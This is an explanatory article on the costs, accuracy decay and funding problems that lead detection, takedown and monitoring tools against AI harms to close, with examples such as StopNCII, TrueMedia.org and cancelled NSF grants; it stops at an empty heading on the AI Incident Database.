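# Why tools against AI harms shut down, and what keeps them running

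## What are these tools, and what does it take to keep one running?

Tools against AI harms find, remove or count harmful material that people make or spread with AI. This includes fake videos of public figures, computer-generated sexual images of real people, and automated scams. Companies, charities, universities and governments run these tools. Some have operated for more than a decade, but many others have shut down.

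A detection tool is software that judges whether a piece of content is AI-generated, manipulated or abusive. Most people who post videos have met one without noticing: TikTok's software checks uploads for child sexual abuse before anyone can view them, according to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, a page from an industry group. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

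A takedown service gets harmful content removed or blocked on behalf of the person it depicts or targets. An adult whose former partner threatens to post an intimate picture can use StopNCII, a free service that helps participating platforms find and remove copies.

A monitoring service tracks harms over time and reports on them, but doesn't remove anything. One example is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It held more than 1,200 incidents when Virginia Commonwealth University described it in *The AI Incident Database* (2025). A journalist can search it for investment scams that used deepfakes, for example.

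### How hash matching works

Platforms find most known abuse images by hash matching, comparing a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known abusive files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a guide from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the shade within each square, then writes 1 or 0 depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the average of all 25. The hash of Ofcom's example picture, read row by row, is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

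The software then measures how far the new hash is from each entry on the list. One simple measure, d(h, h′), is the share of digits that differ between the new hash h and an entry h′. The platform treats the file as a match if d(h, h′) ≤ ε for any entry, where ε is a threshold the platform sets. If someone saves the example picture at lower quality and one of the 25 digits in its hash flips, the distance is 1/25, or 0.04, so the copy still matches at a threshold of 0.1.

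A looser threshold catches more altered copies and also more innocent pictures. If the digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, two 25-digit hashes would agree to within two digits about once in 100,000 comparisons. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3,224,085 hashes on its list at the end of 2025, according to *All-time hash data*, so each innocent upload would produce about 31 false matches on average. With 64 digits, the length of several common hashes, and a threshold of six digits, the rate would drop to roughly one false match per 69,000 uploads. A platform that takes in ten million pictures a day would still get about 145 false matches daily. Real pictures have features in common, such as bright skies, so the true rate for a hash this simple is probably higher.

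Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole string. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the service uses tolerant hashes for photos and the cryptographic hash MD5 for videos. A clipped video therefore needs a new hash, and heavy cropping or a filter can also stop a photo from matching.

Because matches can be wrong, people check at least some of them. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises more review where a platform has set a loose threshold or where nobody has verified the hashes. StopNCII's design makes unverified hashes common. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that the victim's own device computes the hash and the picture never leaves it. Nobody at the charity behind the service has seen the image, so the platform's reviewer may be the first outsider to see it.

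The response to a confirmed match depends on the material. US law requires companies to report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that can pass cases to the police. If the match is an intimate image of an adult, the platform removes it if it breaks the platform's own rules, and StopNCII doesn't report it to the police.

### Classifiers, and why new images slip past a list

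A classifier is a model that gives new content a score for a category such as "fake" or "toxic". Engineers train it on examples, such as abusive and harmless pictures, and it then scores each upload by how closely it resembles the abusive ones. Uploads with high scores go to a reviewer. Hash matching gives strong evidence that a file is a copy of a known one. A classifier gives only a probability, but it can assess pictures that no one has examined before. Once a reviewer confirms that a new image is abusive, its hash is added to the list so that hash matching can detect later copies.

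Jasper (2022) wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched previously identified material. That figure predates the wide use of image generators and excludes any new images that Google's classifier missed. In the Tech Coalition's 2023 survey, 89% of member companies used at least one image hash matcher and 57% used a classifier for unknown material.

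A hash list holds only the fingerprints of files that someone has already found and confirmed, so a newly generated image has no match. This is true even if the list includes other images of the same subject, because the hash depends on the arrangement of light and dark in the image. Ofcom points out that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while similar photographs of two different hamburgers may. So when an offender uses AI to make a new picture of a child whose earlier abuse images are already on the lists, hash matching misses the new file. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* calls such content "inherently unknown".

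The gap closes for an individual image after somebody detects it. The IWF adds realistic generated images to its list, as it does photographs. It confirmed 4,586 of them in 2025, about 1% of the abuse images it recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Adults who appear in sexual deepfakes face a similar limit. StopNCII accepts deepfakes, but only from a person who has a copy to hash, so it is little help to someone who has only heard that one exists.

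### What a running service needs

Keeping one of these tools running takes money, staff, computing power, fresh training data, access to platform data, legal permission, and an owner who still wants to run it. Losing any one of these can shut a tool down.

It takes money to run a tool as well as to build it. Meta provided the initial funding for the infrastructure of Take It Down, the hash service that NCMEC runs for people who appear in sexual images taken when they were under 18, but a service also has running costs every year after that. *Funding the AIID Part 1* makes the same distinction for the AI Incident Database, which it says needs "sustaining funding in addition to project funding".

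Much of the money goes on people. In 2025, IWF staff personally viewed and assessed 514,831 images and videos. The money also pays for engineers, lawyers, and counselling for those who view abuse as part of their job. Computing costs grow with traffic. In one 30-day period in 2022, outside organisations ran more than four billion images through Google's classifier.

Classifiers need recent examples because their accuracy falls as generators change, but the law bars most organisations from holding examples of CSAM. Ofcom knew of no method for converting a hash list from one hash function to another. An operator that switches functions may therefore have to rebuild its list if it has not kept the original files, which can be costly or illegal to keep.

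Platforms control most of the data. StopNCII and Take It Down work only with companies that have agreed to take part, and neither works on encrypted messages. Monitoring groups often depend on an API, an interface that lets their programs collect a platform's posts, and the platform can close it.

Legal permission can also expire. EU privacy rules generally restrict the processing of private communications, so a company that scans messages for abuse wants a rule that clearly permits scanning. The current rule is temporary and expires on 3 April 2028, according to the IWF.

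An owner's willingness to keep a tool running is harder to secure than any of these, since a company may decide that its engineers' time is better spent on other work. Regulators can provide some of the motivation. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommends that certain platforms use hash matching, with a list at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure took effect on 30 September 2026, and by late October several high-risk sites were installing StopNCII's system, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026).

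### What it costs, and why those who benefit seldom pay

A simple formula describes the yearly bill:

C = F + c × V

Here F is fixed staff and legal costs, c is the cost of handling one item, and V is the number of items. The cost per item covers computing and human review, so c = k + p × r, where k is the computing cost per item, p is the share of items that go to a reviewer, and r is the cost of one review.

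In an invented example, a small image-checking service spends £400,000 a year on staff and lawyers. Computing costs £0.0005 an image, one image in a thousand goes to a reviewer, and each review costs £1.50, so c, the added cost of checking one image, is £0.002. At 50 million images a year, the total is £500,000, or 1p an image. If volume falls to five million, the total falls only to £410,000, and the cost per image rises to 8.2p. If volume stays at 50 million but the model becomes less accurate and twice as many images need review, the total rises by £75,000, even though the service checks no more images than before.

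Published estimates also show that much of the cost is fixed. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) put the one-off cost of building CSAM hash matching into a platform at £17,000 to £339,000, whatever the platform's size. It estimated yearly running costs of £8,000 to £91,000 for a file-sharing service with 70,000 monthly UK users, and £118,000 to £224,000 for a medium-risk service with seven million. The larger service has a hundred times the users but roughly 2.5 to 15 times the running costs, although the two also differ in risk. These estimates cover using someone else's list and exclude the work of finding and judging the images, which falls to whoever maintains it.

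Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who do not pay. Street lighting is a standard example, and protection from abuse imagery comes close. When a platform blocks an image, the person in it and every user who would have come across it benefit, whether or not they paid. Each therefore has a reason to let someone else pay. Victims are especially unlikely to pay in advance, since few know that they will need the service.

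For a high-risk platform with 700,000 monthly UK users, Ofcom estimated running costs of £33,000 to £150,000 a year and a benefit of £314,000 a year from less in-person sexual abuse of children. The platform pays the costs, while children and the public benefit. The £314,000 estimate depends on a series of rough ratios, from reports per user to children protected per report, but leaves out other benefits, such as sparing victims the recirculation of their images.

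The hash list behind the protection is easier to charge for, because its maintainer can withhold it from companies that do not pay. The AI Incident Database is open, so its maintainers cannot do this. Anyone can download it in full, and the project behind MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* builds a separate tracker from its reports. In January 2026 the database's maintainers announced a one-year trial that offers partner organisations early and guaranteed access to incident data, which in effect makes access slightly more restricted.

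### How services end, and who runs them

Closed services differ in what stopped them and in what they left behind.

- In a planned end, the owner set a finishing date or goal beforehand. There is usually time for a handover, the transfer of the tool's code, data or service to another organisation.
- Closure for lack of money comes when income no longer covers the fixed costs, even though people still want the work.
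- In a forced closure, a court, a regulator, a change in the law or a platform's withdrawal of data makes it impossible or too dangerous to go on, whatever the bank balance.
- Absorption follows a sale. The buyer folds the staff or technology into its own products, and the tool may live on there while its outside users lose it.
- Neglect leaves the service nominally open. The website loads, but nobody updates the list, retrains the model or reads the reports.

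Of these endings, neglect is the hardest to see from outside. It can also harm victims, because someone who files a report that no one will read may not look for help elsewhere. One ending can also lead to another. A lawsuit can use up a group's funds until it closes for lack of money, and a buyer can neglect what it has bought.

Four ways of running these services are common. A nonprofit such as NCMEC or the IWF is funded by some mix of donations, grants and members' fees and is accountable to its mission. A platform's internal system, such as Google's scanning, uses the company's budget and data and lasts as long as the company wants it. A state-run service, such as the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database, which supports police investigations, depends on public money and legal powers. The maker of an open-source tool publishes the code so that anyone can run, inspect or repair it,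 as the nonprofit ROOST does with a rules engine that Bluesky and Discord use to stop abuse.

One tool can combine several of these. Meta and the British charity SWGfL created StopNCII, which SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline operates. For photos, it uses both PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College and licenses to eligible organisations, and PDQ, which Meta released as open source.

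## Why do detectors need constant retraining?

Deepfake detectors lose accuracy as deepfake generators change. A detector that catches almost every fake when it is released can miss a third of the new ones a few months later. Its owner then has to collect recent fakes and retrain it, and keep doing so for as long as the service runs.

### What a detector learns

A detector learns whatever statistical differences separate the real examples from the fake ones in its training data. Many of those differences come from the particular program that made the fakes. For example, image generators often compose a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a detector can measure but people can't see. A new generator that enlarges pictures differently leaves another pattern, or a fainter one, and the old detector misses it.

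*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly detectors lose accuracy on new fakes. It used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. The fakes in the second version came from different programs, about six months newer. A detector trained on the first version caught 98.7% of that version's fakes but only 64.2% of the newer ones. It still passed about 96% of the real videos, so it missed more fakes but did not flag more real videos as fake.

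The team also examined the internal measurements of a detector trained on the newer videos. They had trained it only to separate real from fake, but the measurements also grouped the fakes by technique. The older detector had not been trained on "avatar" fakes, which animate a single still picture, and it placed them somewhere between real videos and face swaps.

Compression makes the problem worse because the traces detectors look for lie in fine detail, which platforms discard to save space. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, studied political images and videos from social media and found that about 87% of the images were only 720p or 480p. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the product of their own company, BitMind. Its AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, was 0.936 on original images, 0.855 on JPEG-compressed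 images and 0.799 on shrunken images.

People who make fakes also adapt. Anyone who can use a detector can keep altering a fake until it passes. Simple changes may be enough. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that speech detectors missed far more fakes when music played in the background, and forgers commonly add music. The researchers restrict access to their data partly because forgers could use it to practise.

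### How far accuracy fell

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(s_fake > s_real) + ½ P(s_fake = s_real)

If a detector scores three fakes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two real photographs at 0.5 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a photograph. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1 to 0.5, has lost all its skill.

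Chandra and colleagues built a test set from 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, drawn from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection site, and from X posts that other users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Seven people labelled the items, mainly by tracing original sources and checking published fact-checks. The researchers ran open-source detectors on the collection, then retrained them on 60% of it and tested them again on the rest. The table gives the average AUC of three open detectors for each medium, with the best commercial detector for comparison.

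| Medium | Open detectors on their original tests | Same detectors on 2024 material | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure may be too high, since their published scores for the three video detectors work out to a fall of about 41%. Even so, the open detectors lost roughly 90% or more of their advantage over guessing in all three media.

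Age explains only part of this. People tended to send TrueMedia items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than a random sample of posts. The commercial audio score is probably too high, because the labellers sometimes took commercial detectors' results into account. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, the level the researchers thought trained people could achieve.

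*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of time, because its images all come from one source. It covers 10,866 AI-generated images that drew corrections from X users between 2023 and 2025, plus an equal number of real images with misleading captions. The researchers ran the same detectors on every period without retraining them. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of the fakes from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025, while B-Free's detection rate fell from 71% to 42%. False alarms stayed roughly level, as they had in the DeepSpeak experiment.

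### Detectors in 2026

Published image detectors do badly on the newest generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them, as released, on images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Half the images were real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best detector reached 55.4%. Three detectors flagged no more than 0.2% of the generated images, and one of those was published in 2026.

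After retraining on 12,660 images from the new collection, the best existing designs reached 87.1%, and the team's own detector reached 88.5%. But on two other test sets from 2026, the retrained detectors scored only between about 50% and 70%. They had learned the features of one collection much better than general signs that an image is fake.

Detectors struggle even more with images that people have passed off as news evidence. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social posts, along with 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised image detectors caught between 15.5% and 37.7% of the fakes. Some fakes were small edits to real photographs. In one case, somebody had erased two parked vehicles and submitted the picture as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared.

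General-purpose AI models did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the photographs. These models can use knowledge of the world as well as pixel patterns. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that fire. But the test contains only fakes that had already been exposed, and a model may recognise some of them from the coverage. General-purpose models also catch a smaller share of fakes over time. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Gemma 3's catch rate fell from 82% to 62% in under three years.

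Paid detectors usually beat free ones. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, and the five commercial services had the best typical score. Lin and colleagues also found that paid tools did better on political deepfakes, and suggest that continual updates may be one reason.

Speech detection has held up better in at least one comparison. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) averaged 95.5% accuracy in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026, but it was only about 84% accurate on each of two families of speech generator, including the one that dominates open-source software. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites earlier research in which other detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard test did no better than chance on recordings from outside it.

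A buyer's choice of detector can go out of date quickly. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's own account, reports that the leader on one independent speech leaderboard changed three times in five releases.

### What retraining takes

The main difficulty in retraining is finding fresh examples. Richings and colleagues got the best results by starting again from a general image model, but only when they had new videos of about 100 different people. With far fewer people, updating the old detector worked better. Operators will often have too few examples to start again when a generator has just appeared.

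An operator has to keep its old training examples as it adds new ones, because old generators stay in use. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model trained on a 2025 collection that did well on that collection's own test but poorly on older tests. A model trained on a varied collection from 2019 matched or beat it on a wider range of tests, including many recent ones.

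Operators also can't retrain a detector in advance for future generators. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested 618 combinations of training methods and settings for updating a detector as new generators arrived. Even the best combination did no better than random guessing on generators three steps ahead.

Someone also has to determine which new examples are fake, which is getting harder. Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics expert, has begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile. Farid remains confident in full investigations, but they take time, and he estimates that a post has most of its effect within 20 minutes.

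BitMind spreads the work of keeping detectors current through a competition that pays participants. Some supply new fakes, others submit detectors, and the test material changes about every four hours. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of the company's detector on generators that a November version had not been trained on. By April 2026, the AUC had risen from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but it includes a poor result. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detector caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

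Retraining adds to an operator's costs even when traffic doesn't grow, but skipping it can increase spending on human review. Updates can also inconvenience users who compare scores over time, as happened when Google retrained its toxicity classifier, Perspective, without announcing the change.

### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI released a free tool for recognising AI-written text on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The company had already reported in its launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), that the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones in its own test.

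Those two rates don't tell a teacher how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written:

- The tool correctly flags 26 of the 100 AI-written essays and misses 74.
- It wrongly flags 81 of the 900 human essays.
- Of its 107 flags, 26 are right, or about 24%.

About three in four of the accused students would be innocent. In general, if π is the share of texts that are AI-written, t the share of those that the tool catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then:

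share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If half the essays were AI-written, about 74% of the same tool's flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate also helps. At a setting where BitMind catches 24% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos, a batch of 1,000 videos with 100 fakes would produce 24 correct flags and 9 wrong ones. About 73% of the flags would be correct, but the tool would miss 76 fakes.

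Overall accuracy can hide all this. In the school example, OpenAI's tool gives the right answer for 845 of the 1,000 essays, fewer than the 900 it would get right by calling every essay human. Deshmukh and colleagues make the same point about their own test, where 79 of the 100 images are fake, so a detector that always answers "fake" scores 79%.

OpenAI measured these rates on a deliberately difficult set of texts, so the tool may have done better on ordinary essays. The tool was already weak at launch, so ageing can't have been the main reason OpenAI withdrew it. But the company did warn that people could edit AI-written text to escape detection, and that retraining might not give detectors a lasting advantage.

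### Workado, and whether inaccuracy closes tools

Many detectors stay open despite poor accuracy. Workado, an Arizona company, offered an "AI Content Detector" from at least November 2022, with a $49-a-month subscription option between September 2023 and August 2024. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged that figure.

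The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the model behind the product. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. On non-academic writing, the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

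When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it described the 53% as the accuracy rate, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison overstates the case, because a coin toss would catch half of the AI-written texts but also wrongly flag half of the human ones. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, well below the product's 74.5%. Still, the advertised figure was far from anything the students had measured on the kind of text customers submitted.

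The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC didn't order the company to withdraw the product, so Workado could keep offering a weak detector as long as it described the detector honestly.

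Other detectors have stayed on the market despite mediocre results. In December 2024, Chandra and colleagues tested detectors from companies including Hive and Reality Defender, and none reached 90%. Both companies were still selling detection services when Deshmukh and colleagues tested them in 2026. Demand was strong even when OpenAI shelved its text detector. Turnitin had recently announced that its AI-writing detector had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

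OpenAI closed its classifier and cited low accuracy as the reason, but inaccuracy alone doesn't predict which tools close. A company with paying customers can fund retraining, or keep selling a detector that needs it. A free service has to find the money elsewhere, and may close for reasons unrelated to its error rate. TrueMedia.org, which supplied much of the 2024 test data, shut down after the elections it was set up to cover.

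## What happens when one donor or a research grant pays?

A gift or research grant usually pays for building something or for a fixed number of years, but a detection tool needs money for as long as people use it. TrueMedia.org, the free deepfake-checking site that supplied much of the 2024 test data, relied on one man for all its funding and closed after less than a year of service. Several American university projects lost their funding partway through when the government cancelled their grants in 2025.

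### TrueMedia.org's election year

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, founded TrueMedia.org to help people spot deepfakes during the 2024 elections. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, paid for the whole first year, according to the blog post *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, whose author, Kim, writes as a member of the team. The money came through Camp's foundation, Camp.org.

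GeekWire reported when the service closed that about 15 people had worked on it, including volunteers and interns. They built six detection models and added detectors from partner companies. News organisations got access in April 2024 and the public in September. By January the service had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips, or a little over 200 a day.

TrueMedia announced the closure on 7 January 2025 in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). Access ended on 13 January, so users had six days to download their records.

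Etzioni gave GeekWire several reasons. The service was expensive to run. He had planned it as a project for 2024, and with the US election over, this seemed "a natural ending point". The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but becoming a for-profit didn't fit its charter. And the flood of election disinformation he had feared never came. There were plenty of deepfakes, but fewer than the team had expected.

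That last reason is weaker than the others, and Etzioni partly conceded this when he said that society was still unprepared for a large, coordinated attack with generative AI and that one could still come. His own plans may also have mattered. He told GeekWire he was going back to the for-profit world, and within months he had helped launch an AI startup called Vercept.

### What the year cost

TrueMedia's tax return for 2024, which the nonprofit-finance website Siviq reproduces, lists $3,002,730 in gifts and $2,675,530 in spending. The spending averages about $45 per item across 60,000 analysed items.

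| Spending in 2024 | Total | Per item |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $1,149,606 | $19.16 |
| Contractors and other outside services | $675,183 | $11.25 |
| Office space | $192,958 | $3.22 |
| "Partners" | $187,529 | $3.13 |
| Information technology | $185,124 | $3.09 |
| Advertising | $118,419 | $1.97 |
| Travel, office costs, insurance and lawyers | $166,711 | $2.78 |
| Total | $2,675,530 | $44.59 |

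The $45 includes the cost of building the tool, so a second year might have been cheaper, although retraining would have used up some of the saving. The figure leaves out any spending by a related charity, the TrueMedia Educational Foundation.

Most of these costs would have been much the same with half as many users. If only the technology and partner costs grow with use, the fixed cost F is about $2.3 million and the added cost c of each item is about $6.20. That split is a guess, because it isn't clear from the return what the partners did. With ten times the traffic, the cost per item would have dropped to about $10, but the yearly bill would have risen to about $6 million. A company that charges for each check would welcome that growth, but a free service would have to ask its donor for twice as much.

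TrueMedia had hardly any other income. It earned $94,000 from detection work, enough for about 13 days of spending, and recorded no spending on fundraising. It ended the year with $442,888, or about two months' costs. It therefore still had money when the service closed, but continuing through 2025 would have required another large gift. The closure was planned, and the cost of a second year was a strong reason to keep to the plan.

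### The revival at Georgetown

TrueMedia released its code on 27 January 2025, and researchers at Georgetown University took over the project later that year. Michelle De Mooy, who co-leads it, argued in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School* that federal law on deepfakes had stalled, so universities had to step in. Sejin Paik, TrueMedia's former product manager, now leads product work at Georgetown, so the new team has someone who knows the earlier users.

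The sources disagree about when Georgetown took over TrueMedia. GeekWire reported the takeover in 2025 and expected the service back online "later this year". But TrueMedia's current website says that Georgetown stepped in "in December 2025, as the original nonprofit prepared to sunset", when GeekWire's wording would make little sense. The website may mean the legal winding-up of the old nonprofit, or the date may be a mistake for December 2024, just before the service closed.

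Nearly two years after the closure, the public still can't use TrueMedia freely. Its home page invited visitors to request beta access in mid-November 2026, and still did on 1 December. *How It Works* describes a closed beta with a waiting list. It says the new version checks images, audio and written claims, but doesn't mention video, which the original checked. The project is active, though, and Georgetown updated TrueMedia's *Privacy Policy* (2026) in June.

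Georgetown provides staff and students whom the old nonprofit would have had to hire. But the new service also promises that human experts will check results, which adds to the cost of each item. Its first known donor is Camp.org, which also funded the old nonprofit, and its website asks for more donations and technical help.

A university can keep a free detector open to everyone. The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* has a range of detection methods to try, and its user survey was open in January 2026. It is a more modest offer than TrueMedia's, as the university warns that the methods are research prototypes and may give inaccurate or inconsistent results.

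### How long academic web tools last

The best figures on the survival of such tools come from biology, where academics have put thousands of free databases and analysis programs online. *A snapshot of 3649 Web-based services published between 1994 and 2017* (Ősz, Pongor and colleagues, online 2017, in print 2019) found that 69% of the services still worked in 2017.

According to the paper's summary, more than 95% of services were running in their first two years and 84% in the third. The body of the paper gives a slightly worse figure for the first two years, with 8% offline. After the seventh year, more than a third were inactive.

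The researchers also calculated a half-life, the time it takes for half the services to disappear:

t½ = −t × ln 2 / ln(N_t / N_0)

Here N_0 is the number of services at the start and N_t is the number still running after t years. If 84 out of 100 services are running after three years, the half-life is about 12 years. The average half-life for services published in the previous five years was 10.4 years. The formula assumes that the same proportion closes every year, and none of those services was near ten years old, so the 10.4-year figure is a projection.

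A later study that included older tools supports this. Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020), in *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services*, tried to open 2,396 tools every day for 133 days. They could reach about 90% of those published in 2019 and 2020, but about 50% of those from 2010.

The first big drop in Ősz and colleagues' data comes just after the second year. The two journals that published more than half of the services required authors to maintain them for two years, and the researchers say that funders generally offered independent academics no money for upkeep. The timing suggests that many authors stopped maintaining their services once the journals no longer required it, but students and postdocs often leave at about that point, which could also explain the drop.

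The type of owner made only a modest difference. At three large bioinformatics centres with mainly government support, 70% of tools were running, compared with 69% elsewhere. The figure was 82% for services with a .com address, but there were only 117 of them. Neither comparison accounts for the age of the tools.

Some of the dead tools came back once their authors were told they were down. Kern and colleagues picked 47 recent tools that had been down for two weeks and emailed their authors. Fourteen were working again within a day, and about half came back in the end. Other tools had moved. *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology* (Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues, 2011) found 72% of 927 services at their published addresses, but only 9% had vanished completely.

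Deepfake detectors probably do worse than this, because more and more of their answers are wrong the longer they go without updates, whereas a program that compares DNA sequences can still give a correct answer after five years untouched. A survey that only checks whether a website loads would still count an outdated detector as working.

The biology studies also overstate how long tools typically last, because they include only those good enough to get into a journal. A journal's two-year rule also gives authors an incentive to keep a service running, which TrueMedia's team never had. The third-year figure of 84% is therefore better read as an upper limit for detectors than as a forecast.

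### The grants that the US government cancelled

A grant can also stop before its end date. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the scientific research at American universities, began cancelling grants. The first wave included about 430 grants worth $328 million, some of them for deepfake detection, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By mid-May the NSF had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, according to Myers's *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (New York Times, 2025). Most of these grants concerned diversity and inclusion, and scores concerned online content.

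In *Updates on priorities* (2025), NSF cited President Trump's order of 20 January on free speech and said it would no longer support work against misinformation if someone could use that work to violate Americans' "constitutionally protected speech rights". This policy reflects a belief, common among conservatives, that earlier governments had used researchers as proxies to get posts taken down. NSF refused to hear appeals on the grounds that it hadn't accused the researchers of doing poor work or breaking the terms of their grants.

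The researchers replied that studying false claims is different from removing them. Myers found no evidence that any of the studies had led to censorship, and none of the grant summaries the newspaper reviewed called for it. One cancelled project was about getting around censorship in China. The agency's argument is especially weak when applied to detection tools, because a program that estimates whether a video is synthetic doesn't assess the opinions in it. A platform could still remove the video because of the result, but the platform would be making that decision.

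For *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*, Indicator found 136 grants that the policy might affect and wrote to the lead researcher on each. Twenty-eight replied. The replies and public posts confirmed that NSF had ended at least 25 grants worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent. At least two of the grants funded technology to verify that images and videos are authentic. Indicator estimated the field's full loss at around $30 million by assuming that researchers who hadn't replied had lost grants at a similar rate. That may be too high, since people who had just lost a grant had more reason to answer.

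Courts reversed some of the cancellations. In June 2025, an injunction covering University of California researchers made NSF restore 114 awards at 45 institutions. In September, another judge declined to halt the cancellation of more than 1,600 grants (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*). A month later, *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (Physics Today, 2025) reported that the database listed 417 NSF grants as "possibly reinstated", so some of the projects that lost funding in April may have got it back.

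One of the cancelled grants was for a tool at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) to detect AI-generated photos and videos. Myers doesn't name the tool, but the description fits Varuna, a system that would let journalists run many forensic tests on a file in one place. RIT had announced $1.5 million from NSF for Varuna, shared with two other universities. Varuna builds on an earlier RIT project, DeFake, which the Knight Foundation also helped fund, so the team may have another source of funding.

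According to Washington State University, a partner in the project, Course Correct gives journalists a dashboard that identifies false claims spreading on social media and tests whether corrections work. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid $750,000 for the first version, then awarded $5 million to develop it and bring it to more newsrooms. NSF terminated the second grant in April 2025, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison*. Wagner is the Wisconsin professor behind the project.

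The team behind Co-Designing for Trust, a project on misinformation in Black and rural communities, carried on without pay. They had written 13 lesson plans and were about to pay students to test them. In *Building Trust to Counter Misinformation*, an article in a magazine of the teachers' union AFT, team members say they will now try out the lessons in their own classes. Work that might have taken six months may take years, and they have lost the money for a website.

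A fourth project, the Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust, avoided the 2025 cuts because it no longer relied on NSF funding. The toolkit, which includes a chatbot, had NSF money from 2021 to 2024 and then moved to a new nonprofit, Discourse Labs, according to the group's own statement in The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), a hostile article in a conservative magazine. Discourse Labs had not yet published any accounts, so it wasn't clear whether it had found enough money to replace the grant.

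### The AI Incident Database

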